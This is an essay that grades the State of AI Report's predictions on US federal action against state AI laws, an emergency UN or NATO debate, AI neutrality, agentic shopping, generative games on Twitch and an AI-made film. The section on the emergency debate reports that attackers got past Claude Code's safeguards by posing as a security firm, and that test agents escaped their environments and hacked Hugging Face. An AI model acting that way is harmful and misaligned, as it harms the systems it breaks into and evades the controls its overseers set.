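Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, two months after the prediction. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 that summer to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill.

The order does not ban any state law, because a president can't repeal a state statute. Instead it tells federal agencies to put pressure on the states. Bateman, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *The Most Likely Outcomes of Trump’s Order Targeting State AI Laws*, describe how this works:

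- The Justice Department creates a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department publishes a list of laws that deserve a challenge.
- Agencies look for ways to withhold discretionary grants from states that regulate AI too heavily. The Commerce Department can use its broadband fund for this.
- The Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission issue rules and guidance on AI disclosures and truthfulness, which are meant to supersede state laws on the same subjects.
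- The White House drafts legislation for Congress.

The order names only one state law, Colorado's AI Act. It exempts state laws on child safety, government procurement and data center permitting, so disputes over data centers remain with the states.

This design made the second half of the prediction unlikely. When the task force sues a state, the court decides whether the state's law can stand, so the order may survive even if the federal government loses. For the Supreme Court to strike down the order, somebody would probably have to challenge it directly, such as a state that had lost broadband money. That case would have had to pass through the lower courts in under ten months. Bateman and colleagues expected the administration to struggle in court, but warned that the cases could take years.

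The task force began work in January 2026. In July the State of AI team was still watching for the task force's first lawsuits and named no case. In October it reported no Supreme Court ruling against the order.

The wording of the prediction is also disputed. One version leaves out the Supreme Court, so a legally doubtful order might be enough for a hit. The scorecard's version includes the Court and requires a ruling; it was on the report's website by July, before the grading. Readers can settle the question by checking the original slide, which is linked in the scorecard's downloadable data.

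The partial grade is too generous because the prediction's wording specifies the Supreme Court. According to the July essay, lower-court injunctions would argue for a partial if the Court didn't issue the ruling required for a hit. If the task force won its suits, or if no case reached the Court in time, "the miss is ours". The published reason for the partial is the order and its use of litigation and funding pressure, with no mention of an injunction.

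One could defend the partial grade under the report's general rules, which give credit for getting the direction right. Trump moved against state AI laws by executive order. But the order was seven months old when the July essay went online, so the team knew the first half had come true and still said that a failure to reach the Court would be a miss.

### An emergency debate at NATO or the UN

For this prediction to come true, State of AI Report's *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?* requires an urgent session of the UN Security Council or NATO consultations under Article 4 of its treaty, which provides for them when a member feels threatened. Either body has to meet in response to a specific attack that used deepfakes or AI agents, so a debate that was already scheduled does not count.

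A plausible trigger came within weeks, when Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool for espionage against roughly 30 targets in technology, finance, chemicals and government. The group got around the model's safeguards by posing as a defensive security firm, and the model carried out 80% to 90% of the operation. Only some of the intrusions succeeded, and the model's false statements limited the damage. The disclosure led to letters from Congress and agency briefings, but not to an emergency session.

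The second candidate was an accident during an internal OpenAI security test in 2026. AI agents running with reduced safeguards reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Benaich reports that about 700 agents joined in after receiving tasks that were accidentally impossible. Agents clearly drove the attack, but no government had ordered it, which may be why the response came from companies and regulators. OpenAI paused some of its training work. In December 2026, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

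The prediction received a partial grade because the Security Council held a session on the risks of AI on 23 September 2026. The State of AI Report names no attack that prompted the session and concedes that an "attack-triggered emergency debate was not established". Benaich's launch essay describes the Hugging Face intrusion in detail but does not connect it to the session. The timing also fits a planned event better than an emergency, because world leaders gather in New York for the General Assembly in late September and the Council often holds high-level debates then. This is only circumstantial evidence, but the Council's 2025 debate on AI was also in September, and it was scheduled.

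The Council's September 2025 debate is the best argument against rating the prediction a partial. The Council was already discussing AI and security shortly before the prediction came out, so a second session a year later counts toward the prediction only if an attack caused it. On the evidence in the scorecard, the prediction is a miss under the July test. New evidence that the Council had met urgently because of a particular attack would make it a hit.

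### AI neutrality

The last of the four predictions was that AI neutrality would become a foreign policy doctrine. It would come true only if a government or bloc formally adopted such a doctrine. Under the State of AI Report's July test, simply picking the cheapest supplier does not count.

The report found discussion of neutral AI hubs but no foreign-policy doctrine of neutrality, so it correctly graded the prediction a miss. It graded the emergency debate prediction more leniently, although the evidence for that one, a Council session with no known trigger, fell about as far short.

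Many governments kept trying to develop sovereign AI during the year. Selected national programmes have pledged about $138 billion for computing power, infrastructure and domestic development, according to Benaich. Some are still in procurement, while others have begun to deliver capacity. But much of this sovereignty depends on NVIDIA, an American company. An index from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, shows countries returning to NVIDIA to build their domestic capacity, and the company reported more than $30 billion in revenue from sovereign AI in its 2026 fiscal year. A national data centre that runs on American chips may give a country more control over its data, but it does little to make the country neutral.

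A US export directive in June 2026 gave governments their best reason to adopt neutrality. It barred foreign nationals, including those inside the United States, from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. To comply, Anthropic suspended both models for all users, and on 1 July it announced that it had restored access. The directive showed other governments that the United States could immediately cut off a critical technology.

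That gave them a motive for a doctrine, but a country can also respond to the same risk by running open-weight models on its own hardware, without declaring any position between the two powers. Benaich recommends that Europe build enough domestic capability to keep essential work running through a cutoff, and use assets such as land with a power supply to bargain. A country that follows this advice would still buy from the United States, but on better terms.

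## Predictions about shopping agents, video games and film

The predictions about shopping agents and video games missed by a wide margin, and nothing since October has changed that. The partial grade for the film prediction is harder to defend, because the film the report cites drew plenty of backlash but there is little sign that audiences loved it.

### Shopping agents

The prediction that agentic checkout would supply more than 5% of a major retailer's online sales came when the best-known example of the technology was only ten days old. On 29 September 2025, OpenAI had launched Instant Checkout, which let people in the United States buy from Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) describes how a purchase worked:

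1. The user asked for a product, and ChatGPT showed options from across the web.
2. If the seller supported Instant Checkout, the user could tap "Buy" and confirm the item, delivery address and payment details.
3. ChatGPT sent the order to the seller's computer system. An encrypted payment token, valid only for that seller and that amount, authorised the payment.
4. The seller accepted or declined the order, took the payment through its usual provider and shipped the goods.

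ChatGPT and the seller exchanged this information using the Agentic Commerce Protocol, an open standard that OpenAI developed with the payments company Stripe. The seller still handled returns and customer support, and paid OpenAI a small fee on each sale. Shoppers picked the product themselves and approved every step, so ChatGPT had only modest autonomy.

#### Why OpenAI retreated

Few merchants joined. *ChatGPT users research products but won't buy there* (The Decoder) reports that Shopify's president told an investor conference that only about a dozen of its millions of merchants were selling through ChatGPT. Walmart offered about 200,000 products there from November 2025, but shoppers completed purchases only about a third as often as when they clicked through to Walmart's website. *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (Albu, 2026) reports that Walmart then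 ended the pilot.

OpenAI changed its shopping strategy in March 2026. Its *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) concedes that Instant Checkout was not flexible enough and says merchants can use their own checkouts instead. Retail Gazette's *OpenAI pivots ChatGPT shopping strategy after Instant Checkout underwhelms* lists some of the reported difficulties: signing up merchants, keeping product data accurate, handling baskets with several items and connecting loyalty schemes. The last two are especially important to big retailers, and the prediction depended on one.

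The protocol is still in use, but for a different purpose. Target, Best Buy, The Home Depot and other chains now use it to send their product information to ChatGPT. Walmart has its own app inside ChatGPT, where customers can link their accounts and pay through Walmart. Because customers complete these purchases themselves, the sales don't count towards the 5%.

Retailers also have reason to keep out other companies' agents, because an agent that finds and buys a product by itself may bypass the sponsored listings that retailers sell to brands. EMARKETER reported in *AI shopping tools gain traction, but retailer pushback could cloud 2026 progress* that Amazon and Shopify had begun to resist outside agents and that Walmart had added rules to its website against agents placing orders. It forecast that AI platforms would account for 1.5% of retail e-commerce sales in 2026, or $20.9 billion.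 That would be nearly four times the 2025 figure, but well short of 5%.

#### Influenced and completed sales

Salesforce, which sells software to retailers, said AI and agents influenced $262 billion of the $1.29 trillion in global online sales over the 2025 holidays. That is about 20%, four times the prediction's threshold, but the July test excludes sales that AI only influenced. The State of AI Report warned that retailers have "every incentive" to blur the difference between sales that AI influenced and sales that it completed.

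Salesforce forecast that AI would influence $75.8 billion, or 21%, of the $357 billion in global online sales it expected during Cyber Week 2026, the week that includes Black Friday, according to 钛媒体's *赛富时预计2026年网络星期全球线上销售额达3570亿美元* (2026). Afterwards, The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026) reported that one in five shoppers had started their Cyber Week shopping with AI. Starting with AI does not mean letting it pay, and Salesforce's *Shopping's New First Step* describes fully autonomous purchasing as still "early".

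The best figure for completed purchases comes from Stripe, whose digital wallet connects AI assistants to people's bank accounts. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), citing The New York Times, reports that Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. Stripe had processed $40 billion in total payments over the same days in 2025, so agent orders were worth about 0.05% of the previous year's total and would have to grow a hundredfold to reach 5% of it. *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (International Business Times, 2026) also puts autonomous agents below 1% of transactions over the period.

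Growth from this tiny base was very fast. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which uses data from the fraud-prevention company's merchant network, reports 197 times as many agent orders during Cyber Week as in the 2025 peak season. The average agent order was $218, against $98 for a direct purchase. Shopify reported that agents were selling 3.3 times as much as on the previous Black Friday, but *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More* (Ehsan, 2026) points out that nobody has put a dollar figure on those sales. The two multiples are so far apart that the companies are probably counting different things. Neither gives agents' share of a retailer's sales, which is what the prediction is about.

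#### How far away the threshold was

The published explanation for the miss cites Instinct, a start-up whose founder, Noah Shinn, reported roughly $1 billion in annual transactions. Instinct's assistant takes requests by text or phone call and uses its own computer to book or buy things.

Even if all $1 billion had gone to one retailer, it would reach 5% of that retailer's online sales only if those sales were $20 billion or less. A retailer with $100 billion in online sales, which is less than Walmart has, would need $5 billion from agents. About half of Instinct's volume is travel, according to Sacra's *Instinct*, which leaves around $500 million for everything else, including restaurants and concert tickets. That would be 5% of $10 billion in online sales, but it is spread over many businesses.

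Shinn's figure is also probably a recent pace scaled up to a full year. The company was only about a year old in September 2026 and was still admitting users by invitation.

More capable shopping agents arrived very late in the forecast window. In September 2026, Meta launched its assistant, Muse, and OpenAI introduced personal agents called dots. On 13 November, OpenAI returned to payments with ChatGPT Wallet, which at first is available only to US adults who subscribe to ChatGPT Pro. International Business Times' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) reports that users see the merchant, items and total cost, then approve each purchase with a check such as Face ID.

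The wallet may avoid one of Instant Checkout's main problems, which was that each merchant had to build a special connection to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that businesses can accept these payments with their existing systems. Merchants still have to let agents onto their websites and keep fraud checks from rejecting them. If they do, the prediction may come true later than forecast, but no major retailer is known to be close to 5%.

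#### Advertising to agents

The prediction's other condition, $5 billion of spending on AI agent advertising, is much harder to check. No public tracker of this spending exists, so credible outside estimates would have counted in the July test.

It is also unclear what such a tracker should count. A brand might pay to show an ad beside a chatbot's answer, which is advertising to a person. It might pay for an agent to consider or prefer its product, or spend money rewriting product descriptions so that agents can find them. The State of AI Report used the narrowest of these three meanings, "paid placement or sponsored eligibility inside agent recommendations".

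Several of the companies building these agents plan to earn money from sources other than advertising. When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, it said its product results were unsponsored. Meta hopes transaction fees will cover the cost of running Muse, according to Landymore. 龙 reports in *用户日增速10%”！成立仅1年，“当红个人AI代理”Instinct估值已达100亿美元* that Shinn rejects advertising because a very capable assistant could push people into buying things they don't want. Instinct intends to charge merchants commission instead, and Shinn says some boutique hotels would pay up to 30%. A hotel paying that much is buying customers, much as an advertiser does, but the commission would not normally be counted as advertising spending.

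None of this affects the grade, because the retail condition clearly failed.

### A generative game on Twitch

The video game prediction was that a "real-time generative video game" would become the year's most-watched title on Twitch. In an ordinary game, programmers write the rules and artists make the characters and scenery. Software called a game engine keeps track of where everything is and redraws the picture many times a second.

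A real-time generative game can replace much of that engine with a world model, a neural network that learns how a world looks and responds to actions. Developers can train one on recordings of people or software playing a game, paired with the buttons pressed at each moment. To produce the next frame, the model estimates

p(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ₋ₖ, …, xₜ, aₜ),

where xₜ is the current frame, xₜ₋ₖ is the oldest frame the model can still see, and aₜ is the player's latest action. The expression is the probability of each possible next frame, given the recent frames and that action. The model generates a likely frame, adds it to the history and starts again. At 20 frames per second, it has 50 milliseconds for each step. In 2024, researchers at Google used this approach to run a playable version of the 1993 shooting game *Doom* at about that speed.

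With this method, small errors in one frame carry into the next, and the model can fail to reproduce anything that is no longer in its history. A player who turns away from a door and looks back a minute later may find a wall. Developers can reduce these problems by giving the model a longer memory or storing some facts about the world separately.

Using AI to make a game's textures, voices or dialogue during development is much less radical, because the finished game still runs on a conventional engine. *The Next AI Backlash Will Be Cultural*, a State of AI Report essay, excludes such games. Under its July test for this prediction, real-time generation has to be a core part of play, and the game has to hold an audience on Twitch beyond "a brief novelty spike". Without the first condition, almost any hit game could count if its studio had used AI for some artwork.

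No generative game came close. From 1 January to 1 September 2026, the five most-watched games on Twitch were, in order:

1. League of Legends
2. Counter-Strike
3. GTA V
4. Valorant
5. World of Warcraft

The scorecard doesn't include viewing hours for these games or the name of the most popular generative one. For comparison, the top games on Twitch in the years before the prediction typically drew more than a billion hours of viewing a year. A billion hours a year is an average of about 114,000 viewers at any moment.

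The ranking leaves out the last four months of the year, but those months are very unlikely to have made the prediction correct. If the leading game kept its audience, a game released on 1 September would have needed an audience about three times as large through the end of December to overtake it.

The list also shows how hard it is for a new game to reach the top, since the newest of the five, Valorant, came out in 2020. Three of the five are competitive games that people watch partly as sports. These games need exact rules and a world that looks the same to every player, which are the things world models are weakest at providing.

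The State of AI Report had already missed an easier version of this prediction. In 2024 it predicted that a game based on interacting with generative AI would achieve "break-out status", and a year later it graded that a miss, with the words "Not yet." It then predicted that a more technically demanding kind of game would become the most-watched title on Twitch. The forecasters Mowshowitz consulted rightly thought this very unlikely. The grade shows no sign of leniency, although Air Street has a stake in the world-model company Odyssey.

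### An AI film with praise and backlash

The report predicted that a film made with significant use of AI would win major audience praise and spark a backlash. The scorecard's candidate is *Thanksgiving Day*, an animated short by Igor Alferov about a bear and a platypus assistant who travel through space. The tools included Google's Gemini 3.1 and Nano Banana Pro image generator, according to The Daily Dot's *AMC won't play AI short film “Thanksgiving Day” in its theaters* (2026). The film easily meets the condition about AI use.

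In February 2026 it won the first Frame Forward AI Animated Film Festival by public vote. The prize included a two-week run in cinemas across the United States. No Film School's *AMC Just Pulled an AI Short Film from Screens After Backlash* explains that the AI company Modern Uprising Studios organised the festival. The screenings were to come through Screenvision Media, which sells the material cinemas show before the trailers.

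PetaPixel's *AI Film is Pulled From Theaters Following Backlash* (2026) reports that when the plan leaked online, people directed their anger at the cinema chain AMC, although AMC said it had not programmed the film. Some people threatened to boycott any cinema that showed it. AMC told Screenvision that its cinemas would not take part, according to The Blaze, which also quoted the verdict "Even for AI slop this is bad." Cartoon Brew reports that many artists thought commercial cinemas should show only films made by humans.

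The backlash was real and had consequences, but the praise is much more doubtful. Frame Forward was a festival for AI films, so the vote shows only that people interested enough to take part preferred *Thanksgiving Day* to the other AI-made entries. It is weak evidence of how the film would do against other animated shorts or with an ordinary audience. Strong reviews from general audiences, or large numbers of people choosing to watch it, would have been much better evidence. Even the planned cinema run would have proved little, because the audience would have bought tickets to see something else.

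The scorecard acknowledges that "broad audience acclaim remained unestablished". A partial is just about defensible, because the report's general rules allow for an event on a different scale and winning a public vote is a kind of praise. But the July essay argues against giving much credit for backlash alone, since there had already been a backlash in September 2025, when a British studio unveiled Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress". The actors' union SAG-AFTRA condemned the character, which had no film and no audience. The new part of the prediction was that people would both love an AI film and fight over it, and *Thanksgiving Day* is weak evidence of that, so a miss would fit the essay better.

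Mowshowitz had given this prediction his highest odds. It may have fallen short partly because meeting one of its two conditions can make the other harder to meet. *Thanksgiving Day* lost screenings at AMC because of the backlash against it, and so lost the chance to win over a wider audience.

The July essay had named a different test case, *Critterz*, an animated feature that OpenAI backed and that Vertigo Films and Native Foreign produced with AI for about $30 million. Studio animation typically costs more than $100 million. The producers aimed to premiere the film at the Cannes Film Festival in 2026 and then release it in cinemas worldwide. The State of AI Report called its reception "the single clearest signal on the calendar".

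Cannes takes place in May, but the essay online in July still described the premiere as a future event. The October scorecard did not mention *Critterz*. If the film had premiered to acclaim, the team would almost certainly have cited it instead of a festival short. The omission suggests that *Critterz* either missed its planned premiere or made little impression.

The shopping essay was also out of date. It still treated ChatGPT's expansion from single items to full baskets as a development to watch for, more than three months after OpenAI had retreated from Instant Checkout. The team may have written both essays before the spring and not updated them. If so, the team had less opportunity to fit these tests to the results than the essays' July date suggests.
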